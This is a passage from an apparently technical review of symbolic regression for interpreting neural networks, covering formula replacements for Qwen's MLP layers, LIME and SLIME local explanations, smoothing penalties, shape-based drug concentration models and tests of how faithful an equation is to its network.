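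Tan and colleagues also extracted formulas from inside a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and used them to build a hybrid, much as Seabourne and Cicirello did with their robot model. Each of Qwen's 28 layers contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary network that processes each token separately. Each MLP takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and reduces them back to 1,536, using about 41 million weights.

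Symbolic regression can't handle 1,536 inputs, so the researchers first compressed the data with principal component analysis. This method finds the directions along which activations vary most and describes each activation by its position along them. The researchers kept 32 of these directions for the MLP's input and eight for its output. They then ran PySR on 6,000 samples from Wikipedia text to fit one formula to each of the eight outputs. Fitting three layers took seven to eight hours on one desktop-class chip.

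They measured the damage by the increase in perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 10.79.

For comparison, they changed the same layers in two other ways. In one, they compressed the inputs and outputs in the same way but kept the original MLP. In the other, they replaced the MLP with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. They replaced layers in order, starting with the ones the equations damaged least when each was replaced separately.

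| Layers changed | Equations | Compression only | Skipping | Memory saved by equations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.44 | +0.45 | +0.57 | 2.7% |
| 3 | +1.65 | +1.65 | +2.25 | 8.0% |
| 5 | +3.42 | +4.27 | +4.56 | 13.4% |
| 7 | +6.38 | +10.06 | +9.26 | 18.7% |
| 10 | +19.72 | +58.73 | +40.82 | 26.8% |

Replacing one MLP with formulas saves 158 MB of memory and makes the model 2.4% faster. Replacing ten saves 1,575 MB and makes it 28.8% faster, but nearly triples its perplexity. Skipping the MLPs saves as much memory and is slightly faster, since there are no formulas to evaluate.

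The paper also claims that the hybrid remains on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among small language models. According to its figures, this holds only for up to four replaced layers. With five, the hybrid matches the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (14.21) but is about 12% slower. The models tokenize text differently, so their perplexities are only roughly comparable.

### When skipping a layer is also cheap

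Replacing one layer's MLP with the equations raises perplexity by 0.44 from 10.79, but skipping the MLP entirely raises it by only 0.57, so the small increase does not show that the equations reproduce the layer well. Measured by average log probability, the equations avoid only about 21% of the damage caused by skipping one layer. The figure is 25% for three layers, 22% for five, 25% for seven and 34% for ten.

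Skipping an MLP does little harm partly because a transformer adds each MLP's output to a running total that carries information from layer to layer. If one MLP is missing, the rest of the total still passes through. One MLP may also matter little for the average token of Wikipedia text, even if it is essential for a particular fact or task. The researchers fitted and tested the equations on the same kind of text, and they acknowledge that the hybrid may do worse on other text.

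The order of replacement weakens the evidence further. The researchers started with the layers that did the least harm when replaced. Most of these could also be skipped with little harm, so even a poor formula would do little damage there. In the first version of the paper, they instead replaced layers 7, 14 and 21, chosen for their even spacing. For those layers, the equations added 3.14 to the perplexity and the identity function added 6.97, so the equations avoided about half the damage. This is better evidence that the equations capture something, although it covers only three layers.

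The skipping control may also exaggerate the damage from removing an MLP. It replaces the MLP with the identity function, which adds a second copy of the MLP's input to the running total, whereas a fully removed MLP would add nothing. Setting the output to its average value would be a stronger control. So would a linear formula in the same 32 inputs, which would show whether the more complicated equations contribute anything.

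### Information lost in compression

Tan and colleagues attribute most of the damage to compression. In the first version of their paper, compression alone added 3.11 and the equations added 3.14, so they put the equations' share at 1%. In the current version, they still describe the two increases as nearly identical at most points. This is true for up to three layers, but from four layers onwards the equations do less damage than compression alone, and with ten layers they do about a third as much.

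The equations therefore can't be close copies of the compressed MLPs. A possible reason is that an MLP receives unfamiliar data when its input has only 32 components, and its errors then accumulate from layer to layer. Formulas fitted by squared error tend towards average values when their inputs don't determine the answer, so their mistakes may be smaller. The researchers also found that keeping more output components, with the number of input components fixed, first lowered the perplexity and then raised it. This fits the explanation, because a wider output passes on more of the MLP's errors.

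For the first two layers, the equations are worse than compression:

| Layer | Compression only | Equations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +89.6 | +106.7 |
| 1 | +4.8 | +1,982 |
| 15 | +0.45 | +0.44 |

The failure in layer 1 can't be due to compression alone, which accounts for only 4.8 there. The equations may have missed rare but very large outputs, which a sample of 6,000 could easily underrepresent. They could also contain a reciprocal that becomes enormous for some inputs, as in the arithmetic formulas. An average over all 28 layers would mostly reflect this one failure, and a list of the ten best layers leaves it out.

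Compression also limits what a good equation could explain. Principal component analysis keeps the directions that vary most, which may not be the ones that affect the model's output most. Suppose one input ranges from −100 to 100 and another from −1 to 1, and the MLP's output depends only on the sign of the second. Keeping one component would preserve the first input and discard the second. A longer formula couldn't recover the discarded input, just as it couldn't recover the inputs missing from the cloud equation.

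The equations are also harder to read than they look. Each of the 32 inputs is a weighted sum of 1,536 activations, and each of the eight outputs is spread back over 1,536 activations. These mappings use about 61,000 coefficients, far fewer than the MLP's 41 million but far too many to read. Until someone works out what the 32 components represent, a reader can't tell what the layer does with a word, even from a formula as short as x₃ + x₇x₁₂.

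### Complete accounts of larger models

Even equations that matched all 28 MLPs would leave out the attention blocks, where a model combines information from different tokens. Other methods for explaining a whole model have also run into difficulty. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

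Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change by December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems directly. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, co-wrote the post.

Lindsey also gives a reason to keep looking inside models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Llama wrote out many of its steps, so a researcher could check them for a missed division by 5. When a model does the whole calculation internally, a formula fitted to its final answers can't show which step went wrong.

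## Tabular data and drug concentrations: local formulas and descriptions of shape

Even a network with eight inputs can be too irregular for one readable formula. Many networks in medicine, finance and engineering take a row of a table as input, such as a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, and no known law connects those columns to the output. Seabourne and Cicirello could leave friction, the irregular part of their robot model, as a network, but a network trained on a table usually has no separate parts with a physical meaning. Researchers have instead fitted formulas to one small region at a time, trained smoother networks that are easier to fit with a formula, or described the shape of the output without an equation.

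### Explaining one prediction at a time

In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains a single prediction with a linear formula. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) describes the steps. Suppose a network has turned down a loan application. LIME creates many altered copies of the applicant's data, records the network's output for each copy and fits a linear model in which the copies closest to the original count most. The slopes of this model show which inputs mattered for this applicant. *Mapping chemical performance on molecular structures using locally interpretable explanations* (2016) writes the aim as finding the simple model g that minimises

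L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the network, L measures how badly g matches it, π gives more weight to nearby points, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

A smooth function looks straight if the region is small enough. Over a larger region, a linear formula can't show a bend or two inputs that act jointly. Fong and Motani's SLIME (supralocal interpretable model-agnostic explanations), from 2025, therefore uses symbolic regression in place of the linear fit. It also adds real data points to the artificial ones. Tan and colleagues built a version into SymTorch that looks for the formula s with the smallest value of

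Σ π(z)[f(z) − s(z)]² + M Σ [f(z) − s(z)]²

The first sum covers artificial points scattered around the chosen input x*, weighted by π(z) = exp(−‖z − x*‖²/σ²), which shrinks with distance from x*. The second covers the J real data points nearest to x*, and M sets their weight. Both sums compare the formula with the network's outputs, not the recorded outcomes, so SLIME optimizes for fidelity to the network.

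### Forty explanations on eight datasets

Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on six classification datasets and two regression datasets. They trained a network on each, picked five random points and fitted a LIME and a SLIME formula around each point. J ranged from 10 to 100, depending on dataset size.

For classification, their main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the formula's and the network's class probabilities at the chosen point, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The averages below are calculated from the published values for each point.

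| Dataset | Inputs | LIME | SLIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| German credit | 61 | 1.32 | 0.00 |
| Adult income | 108 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

This measure covers only the point itself. Tan and colleagues also drew 500 new points around each chosen point and checked how often the formula and the network chose the same class, weighting the results by distance. SLIME agreed with the network at least 95% of the time in 28 of the 30 neighbourhoods, while LIME did so in 18. In one of the two neighbourhoods where SLIME fell short, from the income dataset, its formula almost matched the network at the chosen point but agreed with it only 32% of the time nearby.

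The paper says that SLIME consistently outperforms LIME across its measures, but on the income dataset SLIME had a worse average cross-entropy (3.7, compared with 0.7 for LIME), a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. This may be because the search does not constrain a formula for a probability to values between 0 and 1.

The regression results are weaker than the comparison with LIME suggests. On California house prices and concrete strength, SLIME's R² ranged from −0.74 to 0.81 and was negative at four of the ten points. At those four, a constant equal to the network's average output nearby would have matched the network better than the formula did.

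LIME's R² was negative at nine of the ten points and fell as low as −74, which linearity alone can't explain. A linear model fitted to the test neighbourhood could hardly score much below zero, because even with all slopes at zero it could predict the average. At the worst point, the network's outputs varied by about half a standard deviation of house prices, but LIME's predictions were off by 4.2 standard deviations on average. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings, which sample across the whole training set, but tested it on a much smaller region. A linear regression on SLIME's own points would have been a better control, because it would have shown how much the symbolic formulas add.

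### What counts as near

The choice of neighbourhood can reverse an explanation. For example, the function x + 0.1 sin(50x) is a straight line with a small ripple. Over a wide range, the best linear fit has a slope of about 1. Very close to x = 0 the slope is 6, and very close to x = 0.063 it is −4. All three slopes are correct for their ranges, but the first two mean that the output rises with x, and the third means that it falls.

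Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, found that LIME's linear model can degenerate when the neighbourhood around the chosen point is too small. Almost every sampled point then has a weight near zero, which leaves little data to determine a slope. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* attributes LIME's unstable explanations partly to its use of a single slope for each input, and uses several linear pieces instead.

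Distance also depends on units, because SymTorch by default uses the straight-line distance between rows of the table. One of the house-price formulas adds 79.84 to the longitude, which makes sense only if longitude is in degrees, so the search apparently received unscaled inputs. If SymTorch chose the neighbours from the same unscaled inputs, a difference of ten residents would count as much as ten degrees of latitude, about the length of California. A district's nearest neighbours would then be districts with almost the same population, wherever they are in the state.

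Artificial points also carry less weight as the number of inputs grows. With eight inputs on the same scale and a variance of σ²/2 in each, the artificial points have an average weight of 1/16, so 500 of them count for about as much as 31 real ones. Every two further inputs halve that weight. With many inputs, the formula may depend almost entirely on the real neighbours, which can be far apart.

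### Why local formulas don't add up to a global one

SymTorch's *SupraLocal Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations (SLIME)*, a page of the software's documentation, gives an example with two interlocking spirals of points. A network learned to tell from a point's coordinates, x₀ and x₁, which spiral it belongs to, and was right for 99.75% of the points. Around the point (8.2, 3.4), SLIME returned this rule for the second spiral:

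x₀ × (0.54 + 0.049 cos x₁) > 2.91

The rule matches the network on every sampled point, but this neighbourhood was easy to fit. Always predicting the second spiral would have been right for 99.94% of the weighted sample, and the much shorter rule x₀ > 5.84 was almost perfect. PySR selected the longer rule because its error was exactly zero, which makes PySR's score infinite.

The rule fails further away. The first spiral ends near (15.7, 0), but the rule would assign every point there to the second spiral. Like the short formula for the pendulum, the rule doesn't show where it stops working.

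Covering the whole plane with such formulas also requires a rule for choosing between them, and neighbouring formulas may disagree where they meet. The counting argument still applies to the whole collection, so if a function needs billions of bits to describe, the readable pieces together will need billions of bits too.

Local formulas can still reveal a pattern when they share a term. All five SLIME formulas for house prices contain the reciprocal of the average household size, while only two contain the latitude or longitude. The shared term is some evidence that the network relies on household size for many inputs, but the formulas fit too poorly to show exactly how.

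### Training a smoother network

Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, tried to make the network itself easier to match. They argue that ordinary networks learn accurate but "spiky" functions, which short formulas can't follow. They therefore added a penalty to the training error:

error + λ × average of ‖J(x)‖²

J(x), the Jacobian, lists the slope of the output with respect to each input, and λ sets the penalty's strength. For x + 0.1 sin(50x), the average squared slope is 13.5. Removing the ripple reduces this to 1 and never changes the output by more than 0.1, so training with this penalty strongly favors removing it.

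An alternative that needs less computation penalises the size of each layer's weight matrix, which limits how steep the function can be anywhere. The first penalty acts only at the training points, so the network can still be steep elsewhere.

The researchers tested both penalties on 20 regression datasets, with 50 trials on each. After training a network, they ran gplearn, another program that evolves formulas, on its predictions. Formulas from smoothed networks were more accurate on all 20 datasets. The average gain in R² was about 0.05 with the slope penalty and 0.04 with the weight penalty.

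Most of the gains were small. With the slope penalty, the median gain was about 0.03, and three datasets accounted for more than half of the total gain. On 12 of the 20 datasets, the formula from the smoothed network still explained less than 40% of the variation.

Part of the gain may also come from extra attempts. For each random seed, the researchers tried eight penalty strengths and kept the one that did best on the training data. The ordinary method has no penalty strength to tune, so it was apparently run only once per seed. Formula searches are random, so the best of eight runs would tend to beat a single run even if smoothing had no effect. Running the ordinary method eight times and keeping the best result would have tested this.

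### A formula for a different network

Smoothing also made the networks less accurate. The table shows this for two datasets, along with the average steepness of each function (the size of J).

| Model | House prices: R² | Steepness | Concrete: R² | Steepness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0.771 | 34.9 | 0.843 | 4.17 |
| Slope penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.628 | 0.71 | 0.733 | 1.03 |
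| Slope penalty, λ = 0.3 | 0.559 | 0.39 | 0.621 | 0.43 |
| Slope penalty, λ = 1 | 0.425 | 0.14 | 0.480 | 0.15 |
| Formula fitted directly to the data | 0.427 | 0.63 | 0.097 | 1.86 |

At λ = 0.1, the unexplained variation in house prices rises from 23% to 37%, although Dhar and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small and controlled. The main experiment also included penalties up to 100 times weaker, which probably reduced accuracy less.

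The researchers extracted the formula from a new, smoothed network, so it doesn't explain the original one. For house prices at λ = 0.1, the scores of the smoothed and ordinary networks imply that their predictions differ by at least 13% of a standard deviation. The ordinary network is also about 49 times as steep on average, so the two respond very differently to small changes in their inputs.

Smoothing is reasonable for someone who will use the smoothed network, or the formula, in place of the original. But an auditor of a network already in use needs to know whether a few dollars of extra income can raise or lower a loan applicant's score, and smoothing removes this behaviour.

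Someone who only wants an accurate formula could instead fit one directly to the data. Dhar and colleagues give numerical results for this baseline on only two of their datasets. They also repeated part of the study with PySR on house prices and found the same trade-off between smoothness and accuracy.

### Describing a curve without an equation

In *No Equations Needed*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2025) argue that researchers mostly want an equation so that they can analyse it to learn how a system behaves. Their method, direct semantic modelling, predicts that behaviour without first finding an equation.

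It describes a curve as a sequence of pieces. Each piece rises or falls, and its slope either increases or decreases. The last piece continues forever and either levels off or grows without limit. A standard equation for population growth shows how this works:

dx/dt = x(1 − x/2.8)

A population that starts below 1.4 grows faster and faster at first, then slows. One that starts between 1.4 and 2.8 grows ever more slowly from the start, and one that starts above 2.8 shrinks. All of them approach 2.8. Working this out from the equation takes some mathematics, whereas direct semantic modelling produces the description itself.

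The model has two readable parts. The first divides the possible starting values into intervals and assigns each interval a curve shape. The second is a set of plots showing how the height and timing of each peak, the inflection points, and the long-run limit depend on the starting value. The program then draws a smooth curve with these properties, mostly from cubic polynomials, which can be complicated because nobody has to read them.

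### The rise and fall of a drug

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar tested the method on tacrolimus, a drug that helps prevent rejection of transplanted organs. Doctors monitor its blood level because the gap between too little and too much is narrow.

The data came from an established six-equation model that follows the drug from the gut through several stages into the blood and other tissue. The researchers simulated 100 patients who took the same dose but started with different amounts of it in their blood. They recorded only the blood concentration, 20 times over 24 hours, and added a little noise.

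The six equations are short, but they include amounts that the data don't contain. Because the full model is linear, there is also an equation for the blood concentration x alone, whose rate of change at time t has the form a(t) + b(t)x. But a(t) and b(t) are long expressions, because they have to account for everything happening in the gut and other tissue.

The researchers compared their method with SINDy, which builds equations by adding up terms from a library. In the table, time is in days, and a concentration of 1 is the highest starting level. The training data did not include the second day.

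| Model | Typical error, day 1 | Typical error, day 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SINDy, 1 term: dx/dt = −3.06xt | 0.222 | 0.024 |
| SINDy, 2 terms: dx/dt = 5.56 − 43.1xt | 0.112 | 0.054 |
| SINDy, 5 terms | 0.101 | 16.9 |
| SINDy, 10 terms | 0.029 | 18.7 |
| SINDy, 15 terms | 0.020 | 77.6 |
| Shape description | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| Shape description, limit set to 0 | 0.018 | 0.015 |

The one-term equation misses the main effect of taking a dose, because the concentration it predicts can never rise. It does well on day 2 only because almost no drug remains by then in either the simulation or the formula.

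The 15-term equation fits the first day well but is unreadable. It includes constants of more than eight million that nearly cancel. For a patient with no drug in the blood at the start, its terms add up to a rate of only about 16. After the first day, the terms no longer cancel properly, and the predictions become absurd.

The shape description is the same for every patient. The concentration rises more and more slowly to a peak, falls faster and faster, then levels off. The peak comes at about the same time for every starting level, but its height increases linearly with the starting level, from about 0.6 to 1.3.

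In the first version, the long-run limit was close to but not exactly zero, although the drug must eventually leave the body. The researchers set the limit to zero and retrained the model, which more than halved the error on day 2. The same correction would be difficult to make to the 15-term equation, because no single constant controls its limit.

### When the equation is better

Direct semantic modelling has less of an advantage when a short equation exists. On simulated population growth with little noise, SINDy with five terms had an error of 0.012, compared with 0.015 for the shape description. On a system whose rate of change depends on its value some time earlier, SINDy's error was 0.238 and the shape description's was 0.037. SINDy's library contained only the current value and the time, so it had no term for the delay.

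The advantage was also small on real measurements of tacrolimus. The shape description had an error of 0.264, slightly worse than PySR's 0.257. Specifying the rise, peak and decline in advance reduced the error to 0.243, but the 0.014 difference from PySR was smaller than PySR's own variation between runs (0.022). Fixing the shape in advance also means that a peak in the prediction is not evidence of a peak in the data.

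A description of behaviour also leaves out the mechanism. The six-equation model has a constant for how quickly the body clears the drug, so a doctor can change that constant or add a second dose and calculate the result. The shape description covers only the situation in its training data.

Like the cloud equation, these descriptions were fitted to data rather than to a network. The method could also describe a network that predicts curves, by training on the network's outputs and checking how closely the descriptions match them.

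### From one starting value to individual patients

The original method handles only one changing quantity and one input, the starting value. It also can't describe endless oscillation, because every description has a finite number of pieces. That rules out long-range predictions for most chaotic systems.

*Skip the Equations* (Kacprzyk, Piskorz and Van Der Schaar, 2025) extended it to several quantities at once and to patient characteristics such as age and weight. A small decision tree first chooses the shape of the curve. Each property, such as the height of the peak, is then a sum of separate curves, one for each characteristic. A doctor can plot how age affects the peak and correct that curve if it looks wrong.

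An early version of the method in *No Equations Needed* was used to model three groups in a simulated epidemic: people who could still catch the disease, infected people and recovered people. With the shapes specified in advance, typical errors were 0.011 to 0.019, close to the noise of 0.01. In the plots, the epidemic peaked earlier when more people were infected at the start.

A plain sum is easy to read, but it can't represent cases where the effect of one characteristic depends on another. Suppose the peak is proportional to the dose divided by body weight. Going from 100 to 200 mg then raises the peak twice as much in a 50 kg patient as in a 100 kg patient, but a sum of separate curves for dose and weight gives both patients the same increase. Adding a term for each pair of characteristics would solve this but would require many more plots.

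*Beyond the ATE* (Piskorz, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2025) keeps the number of inputs small by describing the average patient in a randomised trial. Its model shows how the size and timing of a treatment's greatest effect depend on the dose, so a doctor can look up the lowest dose that works quickly enough. But the average curve may not resemble any one patient's. If half the patients respond sharply after one hour and the other half after five, the average curve has two lower peaks, although each patient's curve has only one.

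## How to test whether an equation represents the network

Researchers judged many of the equations in the preceding sections by how well they fit data, which doesn't show whether an equation describes the network it came from. The tests below check this more directly and are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. Before starting, the user has to choose the range of inputs over which the equation should hold and the largest acceptable error. The tests also need inputs that the equation search did not use.

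### Measuring fidelity directly

Let y be a recorded value, f the network's output for the same input and s the equation's output. There are three errors to keep apart:

network's error: E_f = √(average of (f − y)²)
equation's error: E_s = √(average of (s − y)²)
fidelity error: F = √(average of (s − f)²)

E_f and E_s measure accuracy. They don't determine F, because

F² = E_f² + E_s² − 2ρE_fE_s

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, measured around zero. If both models miss the data by 1.0, F can be anything from 0 to 2:

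| Correlation of the errors | Fidelity error |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 2.0 |

Noise in the data affects both errors in the same way, so ρ is usually positive, but its value can't be calculated from the two accuracy scores. F is easy to compute directly, and doing so doesn't require recorded outcomes, so the user can test any input that the network accepts. An R² for fidelity is then 1 − F²/Var(f). For a classifier, the simplest equivalent is the share of inputs that the equation and the network put in the same class. Even if both are right 90% of the time, they can disagree on up to 20% of inputs.

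Bagrow and Bongard instead use "symbolic fidelity" to mean the share of a Kolmogorov–Arnold network's active curves that a short expression can match within a set tolerance. This gives an early indication of how much of the network a search could express in symbols. But they point out that even a network with a perfect score can have a cumbersome overall formula.

### Matching values with the wrong slopes

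A low fidelity error doesn't guarantee that the equation responds to changes in its inputs as the network does. Behmer, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman-α Forest Emulator*, tested this on a model of the absorption pattern that hydrogen gas leaves in the light of distant quasars. Their model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that interpolates between examples, and not a neural network, but the same test works for both. It predicts the strength of the pattern at different scales from 11 physical parameters. They used PySR to extract a separate equation for each parameter, then compared slopes:

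slope error = median of |slope of equation / slope of model − 1|

The median is over the scales. An equation counted as faithful if its slope error was at most 0.25. The table shows four of the 11 equations, with errors at the higher of two resolutions.

| Parameter | Average error | Largest error | Slope test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tilt of the early universe's density variations | 5.16% | 10.78% | passed |
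| Hubble parameter | 1.68% | 10.50% | failed |
| Black-hole feedback | 0.38% | 2.09% | failed |
| Optical depth of the gas | 0.24% | 1.21% | passed |

The equation for black-hole feedback is among the most accurate, but it gets the effect of the feedback wrong. Feedback barely changes the pattern, so an equation without it would still fit well. In shorter early searches, six of the 11 equations left out the parameter they were meant to describe.

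The repair was to add the slopes to the error that the search minimises:

loss = average of (s − f)² + 5 × average of (slope of s − slope of f)²

Nine of the 11 equations passed once the search used this loss. Behmer and colleagues acknowledge that training on slopes and then scoring the equations on slopes is somewhat ad hoc. The score also covers only one reference point for each parameter, so an equation that passes could still have the wrong slope elsewhere.

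The result also depends on which functions the search can use. When it could use sines and cosines, the slopes were wrong by more than a factor of ten because the fitted formulas oscillated. The researchers also replaced ordinary division with x/√(1 + y²), which behaves like division when y is large but never divides by zero. The same replacement would have prevented the spikes in the formulas for Llama's arithmetic.

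### Patterns in the residuals

The residual is the difference f − s at each input. When a formula describes measurements, part of the residual is noise. A network normally gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so the whole residual is a real difference between the network and the equation. The user can plot the residual against each input variable and look for a pattern.

The pendulum shows how a pattern in the residuals can identify a missing term. The exact period ratio exceeds 1 + θ²/16 by 0.00027 at 30° and by 0.0046 at 60°. Doubling the angle multiplies the residual by about 17, close to the factor of 16 expected from a missing θ⁴ term. The next term of the series is 11θ⁴/3072.

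Plotting the residuals against one input at a time can miss interactions. Suppose the equation is missing an x₁x₂ term, and both inputs vary independently and evenly around zero. At any value of either input, the positive and negative residuals cancel on average. A plot against both inputs would show the pattern, as would a small flexible model trained to predict the residuals.

Behmer and colleagues found an interaction between parameters when they combined their equations. Each equation described the effect of one parameter with the others held fixed, and the combined model multiplied these effects. They compared the combined model with the original at 256 new combinations of parameters. The error reached about 10% when they varied three parameters that all describe how quasars heated the gas. Those parameters influence each other's effects, which no set of single-parameter equations can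 represent.

Residuals can also show where a correction would help most. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026) replaces the learned steps of a graph network with formulas and can add linear corrections to them. One version corrects only the step with the largest fitting error, which keeps the complete formula shorter.

### Repeating the extraction

A single extraction can't show how much of the formula is due to chance. The user can repeat the extraction in three ways, each of which reveals a different problem.

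Changing only the random seed tests whether the search gives consistent results, although Behmer and colleagues note that PySR can give different results even with the same seed when it runs on several processor cores. Drawing a new sample of inputs tests whether the formula depends on particular points, as the five gravity formulas extracted from one orbit network did. Changing the range of inputs helps distinguish a law from an approximation, because a law's constants should stay the same.

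For example, suppose someone fits 1 + cθ² to the pendulum's period and chooses c so that the formula is exact at the largest angle in the data:

| Largest angle | Value of c |
| --- | --- |
| 30° | 0.0635 |
| 90° | 0.0731 |
| 170° | 0.1635 |

The form of the formula never changes, but c more than doubles. A user who looked only at the form would think the extraction was stable.

It's better to compare the outputs of formulas from repeated extractions than their symbols, because formulas that look different can give the same or nearly the same outputs. For example, (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are always equal, and sin x and x are almost equal near zero. If the formulas agree within the chosen range and diverge outside it, the extraction is reliable only within that range.

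Runs can agree on a wrong formula, because all of them may lack the same building block or input. In Desmond's bell-curve test, four of the six search programs didn't find the bell curve in any form, and repeating any of them might have produced another approximation each time.

### Searching for the largest disagreement

An equation can have a low average error and still be badly wrong on a few inputs. Random testing finds these inputs slowly. If the error stays within the acceptable limit on 1,000 random inputs, the user can be 95% confident that it exceeds the limit on fewer than 0.3% of inputs. In a medical dataset, that 0.3% could include every patient with a rare disease.

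A more efficient method is to start from many random inputs and adjust each one step by step to increase |s − f|, the difference between the equation and the network. Gradient methods can do this when both are smooth. The search must stay within realistic inputs, or it may find a large difference at an impossible one, such as a negative patient age. Any large error it finds shows that the equation fails at that input, but the search may also miss large errors.

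Only a proof can rule out a larger disagreement between test points. A simple proof uses a limit on how quickly s − f can change. Suppose s − f never changes by more than 10 per unit of distance, and each input lies between 0 and 1. With one input and 1,000 evenly spaced test points, every possible input value is within 0.0005 of a test point, so the true maximum is at most 0.005 above the largest disagreement found. With five inputs, a grid of about 1,000 points has only four positions per input. Some combinations of inputs are then 0.28 from the nearest test point, and the margin grows to 2.8.

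Interval arithmetic, which Cyranka and colleagues used for their pendulum orbits, can give tighter limits because it uses the actual operations in the network and the equation, but it becomes harder as networks grow. Yip and colleagues relied on a detailed understanding of one small network to prove their limits for modular addition.

It also matters where the equation and the network disagree. Kötz and colleagues found local differences between their equation for the levitating magnet and the neural ODE, but these usually had little effect on the overall path. They checked every suspected failure on the original system, so an error in the equation could waste an experiment but not produce a false report of a failure.

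### Putting the equation into the network

If the equation describes one part of a network, the user can replace that part and measure how much the whole network suffers. The increase in loss means little on its own, because some parts hardly matter. Comparing it with the damage from removing the part gives

share of damage avoided = (loss after removal − loss with equation) / (loss after removal − original loss)

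A value of 1 means that the hybrid performs as well as the original, and 0 means that the equation is no better than removing the part entirely. For one layer of Qwen, the value was only about 0.21, although the increase in perplexity looked small. If removing the part barely hurts performance, the denominator is close to zero and the test can't distinguish a good equation from a bad one.

A value above 1 should also make the user suspicious, because an exact copy can't improve the network. The extracted Lorenz equations predicted new paths better than their network did, so they can't have been exact copies of it. A value of exactly 1 doesn't rule out differences either, since the hybrid may make as many mistakes as the original but on different inputs. Comparing the two models' outputs directly would show any such differences.

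The comparison should come before any further training of the rest of the network. Training may improve the hybrid, but it may also adapt the other parts to the equation's errors. If the network normally runs on its own output, the hybrid should too, because errors too small to notice in one step can build up.

### Testing the whole procedure on known cases

A failed extraction could mean that the network has no short formula, or that it has one the search can't find. A positive control helps separate these explanations. The user trains a network of the same kind on data from a known law, confirms that its outputs follow that law, and then runs the same extraction on it. If the search fails here too, its failure on the original network is weak evidence that no short formula exists.

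Desmond describes a control that changed the interpretation of a result in astronomy. Modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND) explains the rotation of galaxies by changing the laws of motion at very low accelerations instead of adding dark matter. It predicts that a star's acceleration there is proportional to the square root of the acceleration that visible matter would cause under Newton's laws. An exhaustive search for formulas that fit data from real galaxies gave almost all the probability to formulas in which the star's acceleration levels off at a constant value instead.

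The limit that the search found in the real data is not good evidence against MOND, because the search found the same limit in artificial data generated from a formula with the square-root limit. The real data covered too narrow a range and were too uncertain to show which limit was correct. This search was run on data rather than on a network, but the same control works for networks.

A negative control shows how often the procedure finds a convincing formula where there is no law. The user could run the procedure on a network with random weights, or on one trained on data with shuffled outcomes. These networks still compute functions, which short formulas may approximate quite well. If the formulas extracted from them fit as well as the one extracted from the original network, a good fit is not evidence that the original network learned a law.

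Both controls work only if they resemble the real case in the accuracy of the network's outputs and the number of inputs to the formula.

### One constant that stores a whole dataset

Complexity measures usually count a constant as one node, however many digits it has, so a formula can store the data in the digits of a single node. For example, the values 0.31, 0.72 and 0.05 can be joined into the constant 0.317205. Its first two decimal places give the first value. Multiplying by 100 and dropping the whole number leaves 0.7205, which starts with the second value, and doing the same again leaves 0.05, the third value.

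Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, uses a smooth formula that works in much the same way:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α)

Here x is the position in the dataset (0, 1, 2 and so on), τ is the number of binary digits stored for each value, and α is the only adjustable constant. Increasing x by 1 doubles the angle τ times, which moves the next value's digits to the front. The squared sine repeats whenever its angle increases by π, so it discards the digits already used. Steven Piantadosi had published a similar one-parameter formula in 2018.

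With suitable values of α, Boué's formula reproduces drawings of animals, small colour pictures and a recording of a voice saying "Hello world". In each case, α stores the individual values, not a pattern in them. Storing 1,000 values with eight binary digits each requires an α with about 2,400 decimal digits, and the formula can't predict the next value because α contains no information about it.

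A 64-bit floating-point number has only 53 significant binary digits, enough for about six such values. A single constant in a PySR equation therefore can't encode a large dataset, but it can encode a few points. The sine term in Llama's multiplication formula appeared to correct a single answer, and rounding its constants undid the correction.

Rounding a formula's constants is a quick test of whether it is as simple as it looks. If the formula stops working when its constants lose a digit or two, much of its complexity is hidden in those digits. Behmer and colleagues used a simpler filter for some of their choices, rejecting equations with any constant above 100 in absolute value. One of their best-fitting equations contained both 1601.11 and −1598.32. If a formula adds two such constants, rounding them to three significant digits changes their sum from 2.79 to 0.

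### Description length

A more systematic approach adds up the information needed to reproduce the data with the formula's help. This total, the description length, covers the formula's symbols, its constants and the errors that remain. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) measures it in natural units of information, called nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Leaving out some smaller terms, the description length is

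−log(likelihood) + k log(n) + sum over constants of [log(|θ|/Δ) + log 2]

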